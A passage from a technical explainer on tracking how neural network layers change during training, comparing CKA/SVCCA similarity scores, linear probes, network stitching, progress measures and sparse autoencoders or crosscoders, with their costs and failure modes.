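Only the last two rows give good reason to try freezing the layer. At 40,000 updates, the layer has changed a lot over ten checkpoints, its effective rank has risen by far more than the noise, and the loss is still falling. Someone who looked only at the second column might miss this and freeze the layer then, because the score has been flat at 0.998 for some time.

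### Why a plateau can be a false alarm

Slow drift explains the scores at 40,000 updates. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of dot products, so a score of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of 3.6 degrees. Ten such changes in the same direction add up to 36 degrees, which gives a CKA of 0.81, while ten in unrelated directions would give 0.998¹⁰, or 0.98. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* notes that representations usually change fairly smoothly, so nearby epochs tend to look alike.

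A lower learning rate shrinks each step, which can make a layer look settled. In the example, the learning rate falls by a factor of ten. If the layer keeps moving in the same direction at a tenth of the speed, the angle between neighbouring checkpoints falls from 3.6 to 0.36 degrees, and CKA rises from 0.998 to 0.99998. For small angles, 1 − CKA is roughly proportional to the square of the angle, so it shrinks by a factor of 100. The score at 60,000 updates therefore reflects the smaller steps and isn't evidence that the layer has finished learning.

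At 100,000 updates, the changes no longer add up in the same direction. Ten changes in the same direction would give a CKA of 0.999, but the score is 0.9999, which is what ten unrelated changes would give. The layer appears to be fluctuating around one state.

Many training schedules lower the learning rate almost to zero, so every layer seems to stop changing by the end. Continuing a copy of the run at the earlier learning rate can show whether the schedule is responsible. A plateau at a high learning rate can also be temporary. The plateaus in the 56-layer network ended when the learning rate dropped, which is why Egeria unfreezes its layers.

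A late change can follow a plateau even with a constant learning rate. In the linear network described earlier, CKA with the final layer had reached 0.995 before the weaker of the two modes began to grow noticeably. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports improvement during a plateau in models trained on tasks about the positions of cities. Plots of the strongest directions at six checkpoints showed essentially fixed representations after about 15% of training, but the loss kept falling slowly and accuracy kept rising. Weaker directions that the plots did not show may have changed, or the rest of the network may have learned to use a fixed representation better. Freezing the layer would be safe only in the second case.

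Held-out loss can also wrongly suggest that training should stop, because in grokking, performance on held-out data improves only after a long plateau. A researcher who stops during the plateau can resume training from the same point if they have saved the optimiser's state as well as the weights.

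## What the measures leave out about what was learned

A researcher can freeze a layer at the right moment without knowing what the layer represents. Similarity scores and spectrum summaries can't show what it represents because of how they are calculated.

The measures don't identify any feature, meaning a property of the input such as the presence of a wheel. Their scores would be the same if every photograph of a cat swapped activations with a photograph of a lorry, because this only reorders the rows of both activation matrices in the same way. Linear CKA depends only on YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY, which are sums over all the inputs, so the order of the rows doesn't affect it. The canonical correlations, Procrustes distance and singular values also stay the same.

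The measures also don't show how a layer computes its activations. A layer that follows a rule and one that has memorised a response to each reference input could produce the same activation matrix. Every similarity score between the two layers would then be 1, and their activations would have the same singular values.

Nor do they establish that the network uses the directions they measure, which depends on the later layers. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, give an approximation that makes this explicit. If a layer's activations for an input change by a small vector Δ, the change in the output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is about

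½ ΔᵀGΔ.

The matrix G describes how strongly the output responds to a change in each direction, and it depends on the later layers' weights, which the activation matrix does not contain. A change of length 1 changes the output by 0.1 nats if G is 0.2 along its direction, but even a change of length 10 has no effect if G is zero along its direction. The weak day–night pattern in the earlier example could therefore matter more to the output than the strong pattern.

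Bernas and colleagues also measured how much the geometry of the activations differs from what the model uses, in seven language models. At eight checkpoints and six depths, they split the activations into components by four methods, including singular value decomposition. They then trained a mask to keep as few components as possible while preserving either the activations or the model's predictions. The table gives medians over the seven models, counting a component kept at half strength as half a component.

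| What the mask had to preserve | Components kept | Error in the activations | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 |
| Predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 |

Replacing every activation vector with the average would give an error of 1. The second mask therefore changed the activations almost that much, yet the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Bernas and colleagues used a single penalty on the number of components, so 6.6% reflects one trade-off between size and accuracy rather than the smallest number that would work.

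### Attempts to read meaning from SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues tried to find where an image network forms information about particular classes. They chose five ImageNet classes (fire engines, two breeds of terrier and two husky-like breeds) and calculated the canonical correlation between each layer of a residual network and each class's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The correlation rose in earlier layers for fire engines than for the dogs, and it changed across layers in almost the same way for the two breeds in each pair.

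A logit is a single column of numbers, so it has only one canonical correlation with a layer. That correlation equals the square root of R² for a linear regression that predicts the logit from the layer's units. The method is therefore a kind of linear probe that uses the network's own output as its target. The output's meaning comes from the label people gave it. For a property with no output of its own, such as wheels or red paint, a researcher would have to supply the labels.

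The curves are also easy to overinterpret. Two breeds can have equally high correlations with a layer even if the layer represents them along different directions. Raghu and colleagues describe fire engines as easier for the network to learn, but their curves compare the layers of one network, not checkpoints. The curves show that the fire engine score can be read after fewer layers, but they don't establish that the network learned it earlier in training.

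The projection test gives better evidence that the network uses a direction, because it changes the network. As described earlier, the 25 directions that two networks shared most closely were almost as good for classification as all 512 directions of the layer. Raghu and colleagues also tested whether individual units could replace these directions. The network did worse with the 100 units most important to the shared directions than with the best 20 directions, so they conclude that each direction is spread over at least five units on average.

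This shows that a small subspace is enough for the task, but not what its directions mean. Rotating the 25 directions among themselves produces another set that spans the same subspace and gives exactly the same accuracy. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer a set in which one direction stands for fur and another for wheels.

### Different geometry, similar dynamics

Networks can also solve a task in much the same way while their similarity scores differ. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three small tasks, using 30 random seeds for each of 96 combinations of architecture, activation function, size and weight penalty.

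In one task, the network receives three streams of occasional +1 and −1 signals and has to output the most recent signal from each stream. SVCCA separated the trained networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA grouped them similarly.

The researchers then examined how the networks' hidden states change over time. A fixed point is a state h* that the network's update rule F leaves unchanged when the input is held constant at x*:

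h* = F(h*, x*).

Three memories with two possible values each have eight combinations. The networks stored each combination as a stable fixed point, to which nearby states return. Unstable fixed points lay between them and directed the state towards the right memory when a new signal arrived. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near each fixed point, recorded where the state went and turned the results into a graph. These graphs were very similar across architectures.

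This agreement arises partly because the graphs leave out distances and the shapes of the paths. The researchers also had to exclude networks with an unusual number of fixed points, though these were fewer than 10% of the total. Still, the graphs describe how the networks remember, and a researcher with only the SVCCA scores might wrongly conclude that different architectures remember in different ways.

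The agreement was weaker in a task where the network had to add up one noisy signal and ignore another. The arrangement of fixed points varied with the activation function. Simple recurrent networks accumulated the signal along one direction, while networks with gates, which control how much of the state to keep, used several.

Similarity scores had a more serious problem on the same task. In one example, an untrained tanh network and an untrained ReLU network both had a higher average canonical correlation with a trained tanh network than a trained ReLU network did, even though only the trained networks could do the task. A checkpoint's similarity to the finished network therefore does not measure how much of the task it has learned.

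### Probing for a chosen property

Linear probes avoid the problem of naming a feature because the researcher chooses in advance which property to test for. *Probing Across Time* (2021) applied probes to checkpoints of RoBERTa, a Transformer that encodes text, to find out when the model acquires different types of knowledge. The probes add few or no parameters, so that a good score reflects what the model learned in pretraining.

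A probe can still score well for the wrong reason. For example, it might identify parts of speech by memorising that "dog" is a noun. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on a control task in which each word has a random label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores. If the first probe gets 95% and the second gets 80%, the selectivity is 15 percentage points.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used such probes for 12 properties at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. The properties included parts of speech, types of named entity and how common each token is. They also measured whether the loss was sensitive to the directions that each probe used:

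1. They calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations. This gives the direction in which a small change in the activations would alter the loss fastest.
2. They measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the probe's directions.
3. They divided this by the share expected for the same number of random directions and took the logarithm to base 2.
4. They did the same for the control probe and subtracted its result. They call the difference Concept Energy.

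Suppose a probe uses 10 directions in a layer of 1,000, so 10 random directions would capture 1% of the gradient on average. If the probe's directions capture 8% and the control probe's capture 2%, the base-2 logarithms of their ratios to that average are 3 and 1. Concept Energy is the difference, 2, so the real probe's directions capture four times as much of the gradient as the control's.

Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 of the 12 in the 1-billion-parameter model. It then fell for some properties, although selectivity remained high, and rose again later for others. A probe's accuracy can therefore stay flat while the loss becomes more or less sensitive to the directions the probe uses.

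The evidence that Concept Energy comes first is weaker than these counts suggest, because the comparison takes the earliest clear peak of one curve and the steepest part of the other, which favours that order. But Wang and colleagues found the same order when they compared Concept Energy for subject–verb agreement with the model's performance on grammatical test sentences, which is measured without a probe.

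The main weakness of probes is that they can find information the network doesn't use. Concept Energy helps with this, but it relies on gradients, which describe only the effect of very small changes. A more direct test would remove the probe's directions and measure the change in the predictions, as Li and colleagues did with principal directions. Like the taggers of Saphra and Lopez, probes can test only for properties that someone has thought to label. They can also require a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues needed 1,368 probes for each layer of each model to cover 12 properties, 19 checkpoints and three random seeds, with a control for every probe.

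### Stitching two networks together

Stitching tests whether one network can work with another's representation. The researcher takes the layers of network A up to some point, adds a small connecting layer and continues with the later layers of network B:

output = T(S(R(x))).

Here R is the first part of A, S is the connecting layer and T is the rest of B. Only S is trained. If the combined network performs well, A's activations contain what B needs in a form that S can translate.

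In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) used a linear layer to stitch the early layers of one image network (A) to the later layers of another (B). The two networks had the same design but different starting weights. With ResNet-20, a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, most stitched networks were almost as accurate as B. Those stitched after the first convolutional layer did worst, but still kept 80% of B's accuracy.

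Two methods of choosing the connecting layer gave very different results. The first used only the activations, finding the linear map M that minimises ‖XM − Y‖, where X and Y are the activation matrices of networks A and B. The second trained M on the combined network's loss. Training on the loss worked much better, while matching the activations caused accuracy to collapse at several layers.

Csiszárik and colleagues also started with the closest geometric match and then trained it on the loss. Training improved the predictions even though it moved the translated activations further from B's and, on average, lowered their CKA with B's.

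A similar gap appeared when the connecting layer was limited to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Choosing these dimensions by training on the loss gave better accuracy than choosing them with singular value decomposition. This is a direct objection to SVCCA's variance cut.

Stitching experiments also showed that CKA can fall without harming performance. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the connecting layer to lower CKA while preserving the predictions. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. By comparison, CKA between separately trained ResNet-20 networks averaged 0.92 after stitching. Davari and colleagues later showed that CKA can also fall without harming performance in manipulated networks.

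A failed stitch is hard to interpret because the connecting layer may have become stuck at a poor solution. A successful stitch shows that the receiving network can use the information in the other network's activations, but not that the other network uses it or that both learned the same thing. Csiszárik and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes fell surprisingly little even when they stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of celebrities.

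Their experiments compared finished networks, but researchers could also use the method on a single training run by connecting the early layers of a checkpoint to the later layers of the finished network. If the combined network performed well, that would show that the early layers already provided what the later layers needed, even if their CKA with the final state was still rising.

### Measuring progress towards a known mechanism

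A progress measure is meant to detect what happens in a grokking network before its late jump in accuracy. It tracks parts of the mechanism that eventually solves the task. Bernas and colleagues cite 2023 work by Nanda and colleagues as an example.

Much of this work uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which the circuit, the part of the network that performs this calculation, formed before accuracy jumped. They cite a similar result for networks that learn to tell whether a few selected bits contain an odd or even number of ones.

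Here is an invented example of how such a measure could work. Suppose a network learns to add hours on a 12-hour clock, and a researcher discovers that the finished network represents each hour as an angle. It adds 9 and 5 by adding 270 and 150 degrees. The result is 420 degrees, or 60 degrees past a full turn, which is 2 o'clock. The researcher can then run two tests on every earlier checkpoint:

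- **Keep only the directions that encode the angles.** If the loss on new sums falls from one checkpoint to the next, the mechanism is becoming more accurate, even if memorised answers still spoil the output of the full network.
- **Remove only those directions.** If this does more and more damage to the training sums, the network is coming to rely on the mechanism.

These tests would explain more than a change in rank, because they would show whether the network in the example was learning to add angles. The falling rank that Yunis observed during grokking doesn't show which calculation the networks had learned.

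To build a measure based on a network's final mechanism, someone first has to understand the finished network. That is feasible for a small network with one well-defined task, but much harder for a language model that learns many tasks at once. Such a measure can also miss a different mechanism that the network used earlier in training but no longer uses.

### Following features across checkpoints

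Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features without naming them first. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers try to work out its meaning from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

These features are difficult to follow through training because separately trained dictionaries list them in different orders and may divide the activations differently. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested both separate dictionaries and a single dictionary from the final checkpoint on the output weights of a small Pythia model. The single dictionary failed on the early checkpoints, while the 32 separate ones had no common numbering and needed many more active features.

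A crosscoder learns one set of features for all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. If aₜ(x) is the activation vector for input x at checkpoint t, the crosscoder calculates

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ.

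The vector f(x) contains the strengths of the features, and σ sets weak ones to zero. All checkpoints share these strengths, but each has its own matrix Dₜ, whose columns are the features' directions at that checkpoint. The training loss penalises reconstruction errors and active features. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint, its column there shrinks towards zero, so the column's length shows how strongly the feature is present. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect when each feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the columns grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.867.

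Some features existed in the untrained networks and gradually faded during training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen before, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, and the complexity ratings came from another language model.

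These results may also explain some changes in rank. The number of dimensions the features effectively occupied fell and then rose around step 1,000, much like the early fall and recovery of effective rank in Pythia. Ge and colleagues suggest that the original features are compressed to make room for new ones. Most features also turned so sharply around this step that their old and new directions were nearly perpendicular. CKA would miss such a change if all the directions rotated together.

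The strongest evidence that the model uses these features comes from removing them. In one task, the smaller model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features for the phrase between the noun and the verb. Across this task and two others, removing a few tens of features disrupted performance and keeping only a few tens restored it, but no similarity score or rank could have identified which features to remove or keep.

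*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared sets of two or three checkpoints and found that features kept changing after accuracy had stopped improving, developing from detectors of particular word fragments into detectors of broader grammatical groups. For one feature, which detected the fragment "man", 52% of the total effect across three checkpoints came from the one after 1 billion training tokens, 1% from the one after 4 billion and 46% from the one after 286 billion. The model may have lost this feature and relearned it, or the crosscoder may have combined two different features.

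Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. They matched features whose activations on the same tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher. They also arranged the features in a hierarchy, in which a broad feature is active on many of the tokens that activate narrower ones. About 50 broad features in each model persisted through most of training. The table shows how much the loss rose, in nats, when they removed these features or a similar number of others.

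| Features removed | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Pythia, 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Bottom of the hierarchy, matched for how often they are active | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Persistent features mattered most in both models, but in the smaller model the 95% intervals for the more and less persistent broad features overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). In the larger model, features at the bottom of the hierarchy mattered more than the less persistent broad features, so a feature's place in the hierarchy does not reliably indicate its importance.

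Removing one feature at a time did not reveal the difference between the groups, so such tests can miss features that matter together. Most of the damage came from features related to the boundaries between bytes of text, not from those with a clear meaning. About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active in the untrained model, so finding a feature in a trained network doesn't establish that training created it.

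All of these results depend on which features the dictionary contains, and that varies with its size, the penalty on active features and the choice of checkpoints. Ge and colleagues found that their crosscoder sometimes split one concept into several features with slightly different activations. Their method also calculates each feature's strength from all the checkpoints at once, so a high strength on an input is not evidence that an early checkpoint responded to that input.

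Crosscoders are also large. The one for the smaller model has 98,304 features and covers 32 checkpoints, so it needs about 4.8 billion weights to describe a single layer, about 30 times as many as the whole language model has.

### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, so the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Method | Question it can answer | Cost | Main failure |
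|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores and spectrum summaries | How much has the layer changed, and how is its variance spread? | Matrix calculations for each layer and checkpoint | They identify no feature and don't show what the network uses |
| Linear probes | Can a chosen property be read from the layer? | Labelled data, and a probe and control for each property, layer and checkpoint | They can find information that the network doesn't use |
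| Stitching | Can another network's later layers use this representation? | A trained connecting layer for each comparison | It can succeed between networks that learned different tasks |
| Progress measures | How much of a known mechanism has formed? | A detailed analysis of the finished network, then tests at each checkpoint | They require the mechanism to be known in advance |
| Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders | Which candidate features are present, and when? | Large dictionaries, with crosscoders growing in proportion to the number of checkpoints | The features depend on how the dictionary was trained |
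| Removing features or directions | Does the network need them for a given task? | Extra runs of the network for each group removed | Testing features singly can miss their joint importance |
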